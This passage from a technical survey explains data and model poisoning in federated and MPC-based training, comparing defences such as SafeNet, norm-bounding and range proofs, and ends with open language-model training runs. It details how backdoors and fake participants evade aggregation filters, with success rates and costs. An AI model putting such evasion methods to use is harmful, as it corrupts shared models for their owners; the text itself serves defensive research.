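Some organisations don't want to rely on outside servers at all. *Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) describes two large North American banks that wanted to detect money laundering together but would not let the secrecy of their data depend on a competitor's good behaviour. Another potential user was a healthcare provider that wanted to predict flu outbreaks from the records of seven medical organisations. Under Helen's threat model, each organisation has to trust only itself. The owners do the computing, so m = N, and all but one of them may be malicious. In the flu example, even if six organisations conspired against the seventh, they would learn nothing about its data except what the final model reveals.

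Helen trains linear models, such as a weighted sum of risk factors, for groups of about ten organisations or fewer. It works as follows:

1. The owners jointly create an encryption key. Anyone can encrypt with it, but decryption requires all of them.
2. Each owner condenses its data into summaries whose size depends on the number of features and not on the number of records. It encrypts the summaries and sends them to the others.
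3. In each round, each owner fits a local model from its summaries and the encrypted joint model. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation is correct and uses the committed summaries without revealing them.
4. The owners combine their local results into a new joint model with an MPC protocol, and after a fixed number of rounds they decrypt it together.

Condensing the data makes the strong bound practical. With four owners, each holding 100,000 records with 90 features, Helen trains a model in less than three hours. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a standard training method in a general-purpose malicious-secure MPC system would take three months.

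Helen can't guarantee an output, as the theorems for a corrupt majority predict. Any owner can stop the group from getting a model by refusing to take part, and misbehaving owners can leave some of the others without the final model. Zheng and colleagues leave this problem to the law, since the honest owners can easily detect such behaviour.

Helen also doesn't protect against false data. An owner can't switch datasets halfway or copy another owner's encrypted input, but it can choose any dataset at the start. In effect, Helen reduces model poisoning to data poisoning, because an owner has to compute its local results correctly from some dataset. The combining step is essentially an average, so the only limit on the effect of one bad dataset is a check that the encrypted summaries lie within a permitted range. Helen's bound of m − 1 therefore applies to secrecy and correct computation, but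 no corresponding value of t guarantees an accurate model.

### SafeNet gives each owner one vote

SafeNet, the majority-vote system mentioned earlier, limits the effect of false data by keeping the owners' contributions separate. Ordinary MPC training produces one model from all the data, a fraction t/m of which may be poisoned. In SafeNet, t poisoned owners can corrupt at most t of the m models.

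1. Each owner sets aside part of its data for validation (10% in the experiments) and trains a model on the rest.
2. It splits the model and the validation data into shares and sends them to the servers.
3. The servers pool the validation data and measure the accuracy of every model inside the MPC protocol. They exclude models whose accuracy is not above a threshold φ. The pass marks also exist only as shares, so no server learns which models failed.
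4. To classify a new example, the servers run all remaining models on it, again on shares, and output the class with the most votes.

In the ideal functionality, the validation set is D_i, the finished model is a_i, and the output is the collection of models with its pass marks.

Sharing finished models allows model poisoning, but each owner still has only one vote. This vote is the main defence, rather than the filter in step 3, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary examples and so passes the filter's accuracy test. The honest owners' models have to outvote it. The filter removes plainly bad models, including those from honest owners whose data don't suit the task.

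Owners without enough computing power can share their training data instead and let the servers train a separate model for each of them. When two of ten owners did this, SafeNet was still 1.8 times faster than ordinary MPC training.

### How many poisoned owners the vote tolerates

Suppose every honest owner's model is wrong with probability at most p, and every poisoned model is always wrong. The expected number of wrong votes is then at most t + (m − t)p. The vote is likely to be right if this number is below m/2, which gives

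t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

The informal version of the theorem allows t to equal the limit, but the proof requires t to be strictly below it. If honest models never make mistakes, the limit is m/2, the same as for the median. The limit falls as honest models get worse, because their mistakes add to the poisoned votes. With 20 owners, the vote tolerates 8 poisoned owners at p = 0.1, 5 at p = 0.3 and 3 at p = 0.4.

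Chaudhari and colleagues work out how accurate the honest models must be when two of ten owners are poisoned and the filter threshold is 0.3. If each honest model is wrong a fraction p of the time, the vote requires 2 + 8p < 5, so p must be below 0.375. The filter requires 8(1 − p) > 3, or p < 0.625, because the poisoned owners also supply a fifth of the validation data and could label all of it so that honest models fail. The vote's condition is stricter, so the honest models must be wrong less than 37.5% of the time. The pooled validation set must contain at least 92 examples to keep the chance of excluding an honest model below 1%, so ten from each owner are enough.

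Meeting this condition does not by itself make the predictions reliable. At p = 0.375 the expected number of wrong votes is exactly half, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Its guarantee is

(1 − ε)(1 − exp(−δ²μ / (2 + δ))), with μ = (m − t)p and δ = (m − 2t)/(2μ) − 1,

where ε is the chance that the filter excludes an honest model. For p = 0.2, this comes to only about 35% with ten owners and two poisoned. The formula is pessimistic for small groups. An exact calculation under the same assumptions, with ties counted as errors, gives about 80%, which is no better than a single honest model. With 100 owners and 20 poisoned, the guarantee rises to over 98%.

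All these figures depend on honest models making their errors independently, which is doubtful because some examples are hard for every model. Suppose the task has two classes and each honest model is right 80% of the time, but all its errors fall on the hardest 40% of examples, where it is right half the time. With 100 owners and 20 poisoned, a hard example gets about 40 wrong votes from honest owners and 20 from poisoned ones. The vote therefore fails on nearly all hard examples, and accuracy is about 60% instead of the predicted 98%. Adding owners doesn't help, because the same examples are hard for their models too.

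Using the measured accuracy of the owners' models, one can calculate how many poisoned owners the theorem allows in each of the paper's tasks.

| Task | Owners | Average accuracy of one owner's model | Accuracy of the vote | Largest t allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 | 80% | 89% | 7 |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 20 | 77% | 81% | 7 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 | 72% | 83% | 3 |
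| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 54% | 63% | 0 |
| Handwriting, split by writer (EMNIST) | 100 | 54% | 79% | 7 |

The last column uses the average error for p, whereas the theorem uses the error of the worst honest model, so the true limits may be lower. For the photographs, the theorem doesn't cover even one poisoned owner. The theorem is too strict for tasks with many classes because it counts all wrong votes as votes for the same wrong class. In the handwriting task, for example, models that are right only 54% of the time reach 79% accuracy together.

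### A certificate for each prediction

A separate guarantee does without any assumption about p or independence. The servers count the votes for the leading class, c₁, and for the runner-up, c₂. A poisoned owner who switches its vote from the leader to the runner-up reduces the gap by two, so the prediction is certain to stay the same if at most

t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1

owners change their votes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A vote of 14 to 6 certifies three owners. Three switches make it 11 to 9, and a fourth produces a tie.

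The certificate shows that the prediction is stable, but not that it is right. If 14 honest models make the same mistake, the wrong answer gets the same certificate. The formula also assumes that a poisoned owner changes only its own vote, so the filter must not exclude honest models.

Owners may want to hide the exact vote counts, because an attacker could use them to learn about an owner's data. The servers can add random noise to the counts to give each owner differential privacy, which limits how much replacing one owner's entire contribution can change the probabilities of the possible outputs. Because of the noise, the certificate holds only with a known probability.

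Cao, Jia and Gong had already derived a certificate of this kind for federated learning in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021). They argue that rules like the median and Krum limit how far the model's parameters can move but can't guarantee that a given prediction stays the same. In their method, the server trains many models, each with k randomly chosen owners, and the models vote on each prediction. With 1,000 owners, 20 of them malicious, and k = 10, about 18% of the possible groups include a malicious owner. In the worst case, all the models trained with those groups switch their votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so the leading label needs a margin of about 37 percentage points. In this setting, the method certified a correct prediction for 88% of test examples on handwritten digits.

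With k = 1 the two certificates are the same. Cao and colleagues bound only the number of malicious owners, and their method runs on one server. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that if that server were malicious, it could reconstruct an owner's data, whereas their own design, SafeNet, hides the models from up to T servers. They compared the two methods on the handwriting task with 100 owners, using k = 2 and k = 4 for the older method. SafeNet certified more correct predictions when many owners were malicious, probably because mixing several owners in each group lets one owner influence more models.

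### Experimental results from 2022

Chaudhari and colleagues tested a backdoor attack and two targeted attacks. Each targeted attack tried to change the predictions for 100 examples. One used examples that a separate model classified with high confidence, and the other used examples that it classified with low confidence. The table shows success rates with one poisoned owner.

| Attack | Digits, 20 owners: ordinary MPC | Digits: SafeNet | Clothing, 10 owners: ordinary MPC | Clothing: SafeNet |
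|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Targeted, confident examples | 83% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Targeted, uncertain examples | 90% | 10% | 100% | 32% |

SafeNet did best on the easier task of telling ones from sevens. It kept the backdoor success rate at 0% with up to nine poisoned owners out of 20, the largest possible minority. In ordinary MPC training, one poisoned owner was enough to raise the rate to 100%. The targeted attacks succeeded 98% of the time, or 94% for uncertain examples, in ordinary training with one poisoned owner. SafeNet reduced the rate for uncertain examples to 21%. The targeted attacks on this task also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 10 and 5 percentage points, which an operator who knew what to expect might notice, although the paper describes its attacks as stealthy.

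The attacks on uncertain examples show a weakness that the independence assumption hides. Honest models already disagree about these examples, so a few poisoned votes can decide the outcome. A worst-case adversary may also poison a different set of owners for each test example. On the clothing task, SafeNet resisted this adversary with up to four poisoned owners out of ten, except when the targets were uncertain examples.

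The photographs were much harder to protect. Each owner started from the same publicly trained network and retrained only its last layer. The vote was right 62.8% of the time, close to the 65% for one model trained on all the data combined. But SafeNet's guaranteed accuracy fell to 51.9% with one poisoned owner out of ten and to 39.8% with two. SafeNet also breaks down when the owners' data are extremely unequal. In one such test on the clothing task, the average validation accuracy was only 17%. The SafeNet paper advises against using the method in such cases and notes that owners would discover the problem early, because the check takes little time.

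SafeNet takes less time and traffic than ordinary MPC training because the owners do most of the training themselves. For a neural network with three hidden layers and four servers, ten passes of ordinary MPC training would take almost four hours and 2.8 terabytes of traffic, while SafeNet took six minutes and 76 gigabytes. These figures cover only the work inside the MPC protocol, not the owners' local training.

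Predictions are slower because the servers have to run every model. A prediction took 26 milliseconds, versus 3.5 for a single model, so the extra time would cancel out the time saved in training after about 600,000 predictions. If all owners start from the same public network, the servers can run the common part once, which reduces the slowdown from about eightfold to 1.6-fold.

Later research has kept the division into owners and servers, though not necessarily the vote. *UTrace* (2024), for example, uses the same setting to find the poisoned owners after an attack.

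### Bounding both groups without secrecy

Researchers in distributed computing also put a bound on each group, but for a different reason. A single server that fails or turns malicious can ruin the model however many owners are honest. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore replace it with several servers that each hold a copy of the model. Their system, ByzSGD, requires

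m ≥ 3t + 1 and N ≥ 3T + 2,

so one malicious server requires at least five servers in total.

The limit for owners is one third, rather than the earlier one half, because a server can't wait for every owner's gradient. ByzSGD makes no assumption about how long messages take, so a server can't tell whether a missing owner is slow or malicious. If it waited for all m gradients, t malicious owners could stall it forever by staying silent, so it can count on only m − t. The missing owners may all be honest but slow, in which case t of the gradients it has are malicious. For honest gradients to be the majority, m − t must be at least 2t + 1, which gives m ≥ 3t + 1.

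Owners send their gradients to all servers, and each server updates its own copy of the model. The copies drift apart because the servers don't all receive the same messages, so the servers periodically exchange copies and use a median to bring them closer. Making all copies identical would require the servers to agree on the order of every update, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider too slow for models of hundreds of megabytes. They argue that small differences during training are harmless because training only needs to end with a good model.

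ByzSGD combines gradients by averaging the most compact group of them, which tolerates far more noise than Krum does. The typical error of an honest gradient must be less than (m − t)/(2t) times the length of the true gradient. With 20 owners (m) and six malicious ones (t), this limit is about 117% of the true gradient's length, compared with about 7% for Krum.

The protection adds fairly little overhead compared with MPC. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report about 32% overhead for reaching a trained model, relative to an ordinary unprotected system, and a throughput overhead of 24% to 220%.

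However, ByzSGD provides no secrecy, and its proof allows the adversary to see all training data and every message. Each server receives the gradients in readable form, so one corrupt server can expose them, and each added server is another place they can leak. With secret sharing, an adversary has to corrupt T + 1 servers to read them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest using ByzSGD in a hospital or bank that trains a model among its own branches, where secrecy between the machines may matter less. They also assume that the honest owners have similar data and that the adversary can't create fake owners.

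*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) tries to combine this resistance to malicious servers with cryptographic protection. It describes a general method for turning an existing robust aggregation rule into a protocol secure against malicious participants, whether owners or servers. The paper claims this is the first approach to withstand malicious behaviour in both roles. Chaudhari and colleagues had already tested SafeNet with a malicious server, though their written proofs covered only semi-honest servers.

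The 2023 method lets the user choose the aggregation rule, so its bound on malicious owners is still that of the chosen rule. The authors converted three rules and found that all three remained robust. Aggregation with one of these rules took about 46 seconds of processor time per round for 1,000 participants and a model of 100,000 parameters.

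## The view that very few owners are malicious in practice

The one-half limit is a bound on the fraction of malicious owners a server could survive, not an estimate of how many to expect. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had been assuming far too many. Leading attack papers at the time assumed that the adversary controlled up to 25% of the owners, and defence papers assumed up to 50%. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations, so an adversary would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

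The four authors, two of whom worked at Google Research, conclude that attacks on overall accuracy pose little danger to large services that run on phones, and that defences that need few resources are enough to stop them. Those two knew production systems at first hand, although Google also has an interest in the answer.

### What it costs to control phones

An adversary who wants to craft its own updates needs phones whose software it controls. It could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, though 250 million of them would cost $6.25 billion. It could also pay for access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or hide malicious code in a popular app or a software component that many apps share. The adversary would then have to evade antivirus software and Android's own checks for tampering, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the app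 or the training task changed.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also doubt that attackers would have a motive to sabotage training. A team with that much access could make money directly by stealing passwords, committing bank or advertising fraud, or demanding ransoms. An insider at the company behind the app might reach a double-digit percentage of phones, but could probably control the server too, and then no bound on malicious owners would help. However, the same paper suggests that a company might want to make a competitor's service slightly worse, and the argument from motive doesn't rule out this kind of attacker, who has no use for stolen passwords.

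### The suggested ceilings

The paper puts the realistic fraction of malicious owners at up to 0.1% for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, this would mean up to about 1,000,000 and 100,000 phones, respectively. The limit for data poisoning is higher because that attack requires less access.

These ceilings are rough orders of magnitude based on published surveys and discussion among experts, including at a Google workshop in 2020, not on a count of malicious phones in a running system. Such a count would be difficult because an operator may never notice a successful untargeted attack.

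The cost argument also doesn't support a fixed percentage, because a budget limits the number of phones and not their share of the total. At $25 each, $2.5 million buys 100,000 phones. That is 0.01% of a billion owners, but it would be 9% of all owners if the phones joined a service with a million honest users. The paper nevertheless applies its ceilings to any cross-device system with a few thousand owners or more.

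Of all the combinations of access, knowledge and timing, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two adversaries realistic:

- One poisons the data on some devices once, before training starts, and never sees the model.
- The other has broken into some devices, reads the current model whenever the server sends it to one of them, and adapts its updates as training proceeds.

The combinations in between make little practical sense. A phone makes its suggestions with a different model from the one it is helping to train, so nobody can study the model in training just by using the app. Anyone who has broken into the phone far enough to read that model can also write updates, and so has no reason to only poison data. Neither adversary sees the honest owners' data, whereas the Byzantine assumption lets the adversary see even their updates.

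### Experiments with few malicious owners

The experiments used public datasets because real services' data are proprietary. Shejwalkar and colleagues first strengthened the known attacks. Owners who poisoned the data trained on up to 50,000 wrongly labelled examples, while an honest owner had a few dozen. Owners who poisoned the model trained it to make more errors, then scaled the update to get past the server's rule for combining updates. The table shows accuracy when the server simply averages the updates.

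| Task | Owners | Selected per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The exact losses for handwriting are uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. The table uses those from the introduction, but the results section reports a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, which reverses the order of the two attacks. The model remains usable under either set of figures.

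These results are consistent with the proof that one malicious owner can dictate the output of any weighted average, because the proof applies to a round in which that owner takes part, and malicious owners rarely took part in these experiments. The handwriting task ran for 500 rounds with 50 owners each, or 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of owners were malicious, only two or three of those selections would be of a malicious owner.

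Two features of the experiments make plain averaging look safer than it may be. The paper reports the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, so if an attack ruins the model in round 400, the reported accuracy can still come from round 399. An operator who tests every version and can go back to an older one would achieve that accuracy, but others might not. The experiments also used small rounds, whereas a production round can include up to 5,000 phones. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, about 40% of rounds that size would include at least one. The paper notes that selecting more owners makes model poisoning more effective against plain averaging.

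Limiting the size of updates removes most of this danger. In norm-bounding, the server sets a maximum length τ, shrinks any longer update to that length and then averages the updates as usual. If τ is 2 and a malicious update has length 1,000, the server divides all its entries by 500. The malicious owner can still influence the average, but no more than an honest owner whose update reaches the limit.

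With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the ceilings reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Even with 1% of owners malicious, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. The longest test ran for 5,000 rounds with model poisoning by 0.1% of owners. In that test, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

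Norm-bounding also requires much less computation. The server measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 owners. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore question whether large services need the more elaborate rules. The theoretical guarantees of those rules also did not always help in practice. With 10% of the owners malicious, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on the handwriting task than norm-bounding did.

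Capping the amount of data per owner works well against data poisoning. On the handwriting and photograph tasks, the attacks had a negligible effect with up to 1% malicious owners, even if each used 1,000 times as much data as an average honest owner. The training software on the device has to enforce the cap, since the server can't see how much data an owner has. An adversary who submits updates directly can therefore ignore the cap.

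### The cross-silo experiment

For organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning, carried out by the organisations' customers or patients rather than by the organisations themselves. In their example, 50 malicious customers are either spread evenly across 50 organisations or all belong to one. The attacks had almost no effect in either arrangement, even with plain averaging. When the malicious customers were spread out, honest customers outweighed them, and when they were concentrated, honest organisations outweighed the few affected ones.

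The paper did not test model poisoning by an organisation, which it excludes because of the contracts and professional maintenance mentioned earlier. The experiment therefore shows that a consortium can tolerate some dishonest customers, but not how many dishonest members it can tolerate.

### Backdoors need fewer owners

All these results are for untargeted attacks, which have to make the model worse on ordinary examples. The honest owners' data constantly counteract that damage. But a backdoor concerns inputs that honest owners may hardly ever see, so their updates do little to remove it.

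Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite modern defences, although a similar untargeted attack fails even against an unprotected system. They also cite an attack on plain averaging in which a single malicious owner made the model misclassify one chosen example every time. The ceilings could still apply to backdoors, because breaking into phones costs the same whatever the attacker's aim, but the finding that such small fractions are harmless doesn't apply to them.

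Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, examined backdoors under more realistic conditions. They built a test framework called TFLlib and used it to rerun six published attacks with the following changes:

- The server selects owners at random, while many earlier studies guaranteed the attackers a place in every round.
- Between 1% and 10% of the owners are malicious, instead of 20% to 50%.
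- Malicious owners can't see honest updates and don't enlarge their own.
- Owners differ in their data, computing speed and connections, and some fail to deliver an update in time.

The server uses federated averaging without any defence. Chen and colleagues average the attack's success over the last tenth of the training rounds and measure how much it fluctuates, because a high score in the final round may be luck.

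Under the usual assumptions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the six datasets. With the changes, results varied widely. On one tabular dataset, one attack remained effective at every fraction of malicious owners, while three others stayed weak. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text. Adding malicious owners didn't always help the attacker. On the shopping data, one attack had a high success rate at one fraction, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed.

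The study supports the complaint that standard tests exaggerate the threat, but it doesn't test the ceilings from 2022. It simulates 100 owners, so its smallest malicious fraction is one owner, or 1%, which is ten times the ceiling for data poisoning and 100 times the ceiling for model poisoning. It also reports no results for untargeted attacks, although the framework includes them.

One of Chen and colleagues' arguments for the attacker's weakness is misleading. They calculate that if the server selects 10% of the owners per round, the chance of an attack over five consecutive rounds is only 1 in 100,000. But this is the chance that one particular owner is selected five times in a row. If ten of the 100 owners are malicious, the chance that at least one of them is selected in every round is about 13%.

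### The defences that platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also list the protections against poisoning in 14 software platforms for federated learning.

| Purpose | Offers a robust aggregation rule | Lists no protection against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployments, or both deployments and simulation | IBM FL, FederatedScope | FATE, MindSpore Federated, PySyft, FedLearner, PaddleFL, FedML |
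| Simulation only | Flower | TensorFlow Federated, FLUTE, FedScale, FedLab, PFLlib |

All 14 platforms offer at least one privacy technique, such as differential privacy or secure aggregation, but 11 list no defence against malicious owners. The other three all include Krum among their aggregation rules. Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake of defences to their complexity and to the computation and extra infrastructure they require.

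The table covers only the defences that platforms offer, and operators may add their own, so it doesn't show whether operators see poisoning as a serious problem. A missing defence also doesn't mean that there are no attackers, since operators are less likely to notice them in a system without one.

### Fake owners

The ceilings assume that the adversary has to take over existing owners or buy real phones. If it can create new owners instead, the cost argument largely no longer holds. Shejwalkar and colleagues recognize this and cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. They answer that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning.

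John Douceur of Microsoft showed in *The Sybil Attack* in 2002 that a system can't reliably detect fake identities by itself. Suppose a server knows its participants only from their messages. It could ask each of them to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary phone one minute, but a computer 100 times as fast could solve 100 puzzles in that minute and pass as 100 phones. If the server tests participants at different times, the same computer can pass under an unlimited number of names. Douceur concluded that a large system needs a central authority to vouch for identities.

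In cross-device learning, the maker of the phone or its operating system can be that authority, by certifying that a message comes from a genuine, unmodified device. An adversary can still create fake owners, but each one costs as much as a phone. A phone bought for an attack is a fake owner, because no honest person ever used it, so the estimate of $25 per phone is also an estimate of what a fake owner costs where identity checks work well.

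### Fake, compromised and hybrid attacks

Fake owners are much cheaper where the checks are weaker. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares three kinds of adversary who submit poisoned updates.

- The fake adversary creates owners that have no real data. Android emulators can run many of them on one machine. They send updates that pull the model toward a random, useless one.
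- The compromised adversary takes over real owners. Their data show it roughly what honest updates look like, so it can move its own as far from them as the aggregation rule will accept.
- The hybrid adversary takes over a few real owners and trains an image generator on their data. The generator gives a large number of fake owners synthetic data, with which they can imitate honest updates.

The cost estimates are for internet-connected devices such as traffic cameras and routers. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that control of a hijacked device costs $1 and that 1% of such devices run the target application. The seller doesn't know which ones do, so an adversary who needs m devices with real data must buy 100m. An adversary who needs m fake owners buys only m devices and installs the application on them.

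A hybrid attack with m malicious owners, m′ of them with real data, requires the larger of 100m′ and m devices. The two numbers aren't added together because devices without the application can serve as fake owners. For example, an attack with five compromised and 106 fake owners costs $500, because the adversary has to buy 500 devices to find five with real data. The other 495 are more than enough for the fake owners.

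The table shows the accuracy lost on the photograph task when 10% of all owners were malicious. There were 1,000 owners before the adversary added any fake ones.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss: 112 fake owners ($112) | Loss: 5 compromised, 106 fake ($500) | Loss: 100 compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1% | 27.0 points | 42.6 points | 43.0 points |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 39.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
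| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 1.3 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Norm-bounding, τ = 0.5 | 78.9% | 26.3 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Norm-bounding, τ = 2 | 83.7% | 58.0 | 73.7 | 73.7 |

The hybrid attack does nearly as much damage as the compromised-owner attack at a twentieth of the price. Multi-Krum easily detects fake owners without data, but it fails against those with synthetic data. The generator is essential to this result, since Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points when the fake owners used copies of the captured images.

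Norm-bounding does much worse here than in the 2022 experiments, where it worked well with up to 1% malicious owners. Honest updates shrink below the limit as training nears its end, but malicious ones stay at the limit. In one test, each malicious owner had more influence than an honest one after about 1,500 of the 2,000 rounds. A stricter limit helps against attacks, but it lowers accuracy by almost five points even when nobody attacks (see table).

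The damage depends heavily on the task. On the handwriting task, with 3,400 owners and 10% of them malicious, none of the attacks in the comparison lowered accuracy by more than nine points. Attacks that used only fake owners lowered it by at most five points.

The prices are less certain than the accuracy figures. The claim that compromised owners cost 100 times as much as fake ones depends entirely on the assumption that 1% of devices run the application. If half of them did, as might be true of a preinstalled keyboard, 100 compromised owners would cost about $200 instead of $10,000. But an operator with good identity checks might reject most hijacked devices, whatever their price.

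*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) shows that fake owners can do great damage without any real data. According to the paper, earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out because they push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. The paper's attack pushes in one random direction throughout training and adjusts the strength so that the server doesn't filter out all the malicious updates.

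The experiments had 1,200 honest owners and 240 fake ones, a malicious fraction of about 17%. On the photograph task, the final model under norm-bounding had an error rate of 89% to 90%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Norm-bounding failed even though this version set the limit in every round to the average size of the honest updates, which avoided the weakness described above. Two other, more elaborate defences did little better, with error rates between 81% and 90%, although one of them used a small clean dataset on the server.

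In a test on pictures of clothing, having the server select 1% of the owners per round instead of all of them made almost no difference. Random selection therefore protects much less when 17% of owners are malicious than when 0.01% are, because at 17% almost every round of reasonable size includes some malicious owners.

### Training runs that anyone can join

Some language-model projects let strangers join training over the internet. In these projects, there is little basis for assuming that the malicious fraction is small, because anyone can contribute as many machines as they can afford.

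INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect released in 2025, learned from answers that outside machines generated. Each machine attached a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to its answers, so that a verifier could check whether it had run the right model. The outside machines did not compute the model's updates.

Participants have more influence in Templar, a project that pays them through a blockchain, because they train the model and send in updates, as in federated learning. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, which Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, measures how much each participant's update reduces the model's error and favours participants with the best scores. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from 2026, also came from a training run that anyone could join.

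These projects check the work instead of assuming a particular value of t. Checking is easier for them than for a keyboard or hospital project because their participants mainly supply computing power and the data need not be private. But SafeNet's accuracy filter doesn't stop backdoors, and a score based on the model's error probably won't either.

### Which systems the numbers fit

The two sides disagree largely about the number of honest owners and the price of a fake one. The table applies the two price estimates, $1 for a hijacked device and $25 for a phone, to systems of different sizes, on the assumption that the operator accepts every fake owner.

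| Honest owners | 0.1% malicious at $1 each | 10% malicious at $1 each | 10% malicious at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 | $112 | $2,800 |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $111,000 | $2.8 million |
| 1 billion | $1 million | $111 million | $2.8 billion |

Low upper limits on the fraction of malicious owners are reasonable for services with hundreds of millions of users on certified phones. Even there, identity checks limit attackers more than the price of fake owners does. At $1 each, enough fake owners to make up 0.1% of a billion would cost $1 million, which many criminal groups could afford. Fractions of 10% or more are plausible for small networks of cameras or routers, and for any service that lets people create accounts freely without checking the device.

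Neither set of numbers applies to a consortium. In a group of ten hospitals, a ceiling of 0.01% would mean that no member misbehaves. The price of a fake owner is also irrelevant, because the members know one another and decide who may join.

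## The view that checks should replace the honest-majority assumption

An operator can't observe how many owners are malicious, so some researchers prefer to limit what each owner can do. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the operator can't enforce these limits by inspecting each update before using it. Revealing the updates would put owners' privacy at risk, because an observer can sometimes reconstruct an owner's data from them.

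In principle, the server could run a rule like Krum on hidden updates inside an MPC protocol. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, consider the overhead prohibitive for ordinary federated learning. Krum compares every update with every other, and these comparisons are slow on hidden values. Checking that each update is below a size limit takes much less computation, because an owner can prove this about its own update without reference to anyone else's.

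### Proving that a hidden number is in range

In *Prio*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) developed such proofs for statistics collected from phones, cars and browsers. Suppose an app developer wants to count the users who have a certain medical condition. Each phone should submit a 1 or a 0, split into shares among several servers. Without a proof, a phone that submits 900 would count as 900 users, because no server can tell from its own share that the value is invalid.

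The phone therefore has to prove that its number x satisfies x(x − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. For an honest phone with x = 1, the proof works as follows:

1. The phone picks two random numbers, say 7 and 4. It draws a line f from height 7 at z = 0 to height x at z = 1, and a line g from height 4 at z = 0 to height x − 1 at z = 1. Here f(z) = 7 − 6z and g(z) = 4 − 4z.
2. It multiplies the two lines, which gives the curve h(z) = 28 − 52z + 24z². It sends the servers shares of x, 7, 4 and the coefficients of h.
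3. The servers check that h(1) = 0, because h(1) should equal x(x − 1).
4. They pick a random point r that the phone could not predict and check that h(r) = f(r) · g(r). At r = 5, both sides are 368.

A phone with x = 900 also needs a curve with h(1) = 0, but at that point its two lines multiply to 900 × 899 = 809,100. So it has to send a curve that isn't the true product. Two different curves of this kind agree at no more than two points, so if the modulus is very large, the false curve almost certainly fails the test at r.

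The servers do all of this on shares and never see x. A more complicated condition requires more multiplications, and f and g become curves that pass through one point for each multiplication. The servers still need only one multiplication on shares, at r, so they exchange a few hundred bytes per phone. In a test with five servers, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system without privacy, while conventional zero-knowledge proofs made the servers 267 times slower.

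The same method can enforce a range. To show that a number lies between 0 and 255, the phone submits the number's eight binary digits and proves that each is 0 or 1.

Prio tolerates any number of malicious phones but limits how many servers can be malicious. The data stay private if at least one server is honest, but the checks are reliable only if all servers are honest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh chose not to protect the checks against malicious servers because doing so would weaken privacy and slow the system. They point out that an operator may be able to remove a faulty server by other means.

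The proof also doesn't show that a reported number is true. If the permitted range for a car's speed is 0 to 200 km/h, the car can't report 100,000 km/h, but it can report 150 km/h while parked.

### Size limits with a single server

Prio needs several independent servers, which Lycklama and colleagues say are hard to arrange in practice. Their system, RoFL, adds the check to secure aggregation with one server. It relies on commitments, which hide a number but prevent its owner from later claiming it was a different one. A typical commitment to a number x is g^x · h^s, where g and h are public and s is a random number that hides x.

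1. As in norm-bounding, the server sets a maximum length c, but here honest owners shrink longer updates themselves.
2. Each owner commits to every entry of its update and sends the commitments with the masked update.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the squares of the committed entries add up to at most c². One way to do this is to write the difference between c² and that sum in binary and prove that each digit is 0 or 1. If the sum is too large, the difference is negative and has no such digits.
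4. The server rejects updates whose proofs fail. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the server can also check that the unmasked total matches the updates the owners committed to.

*EIFFeL* (2021) generalises this idea to arbitrary checks on hidden updates. With 100 owners, 10% of them malicious, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

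Checks take more computation on larger models. In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) measured RoFL's computation time at almost five minutes for 62,000 parameters and 79 minutes for 818,000. Their own system, which uses several servers, took about a second in both cases. They also classify RoFL and EIFFeL as insecure against a malicious server.

### How much influence remains

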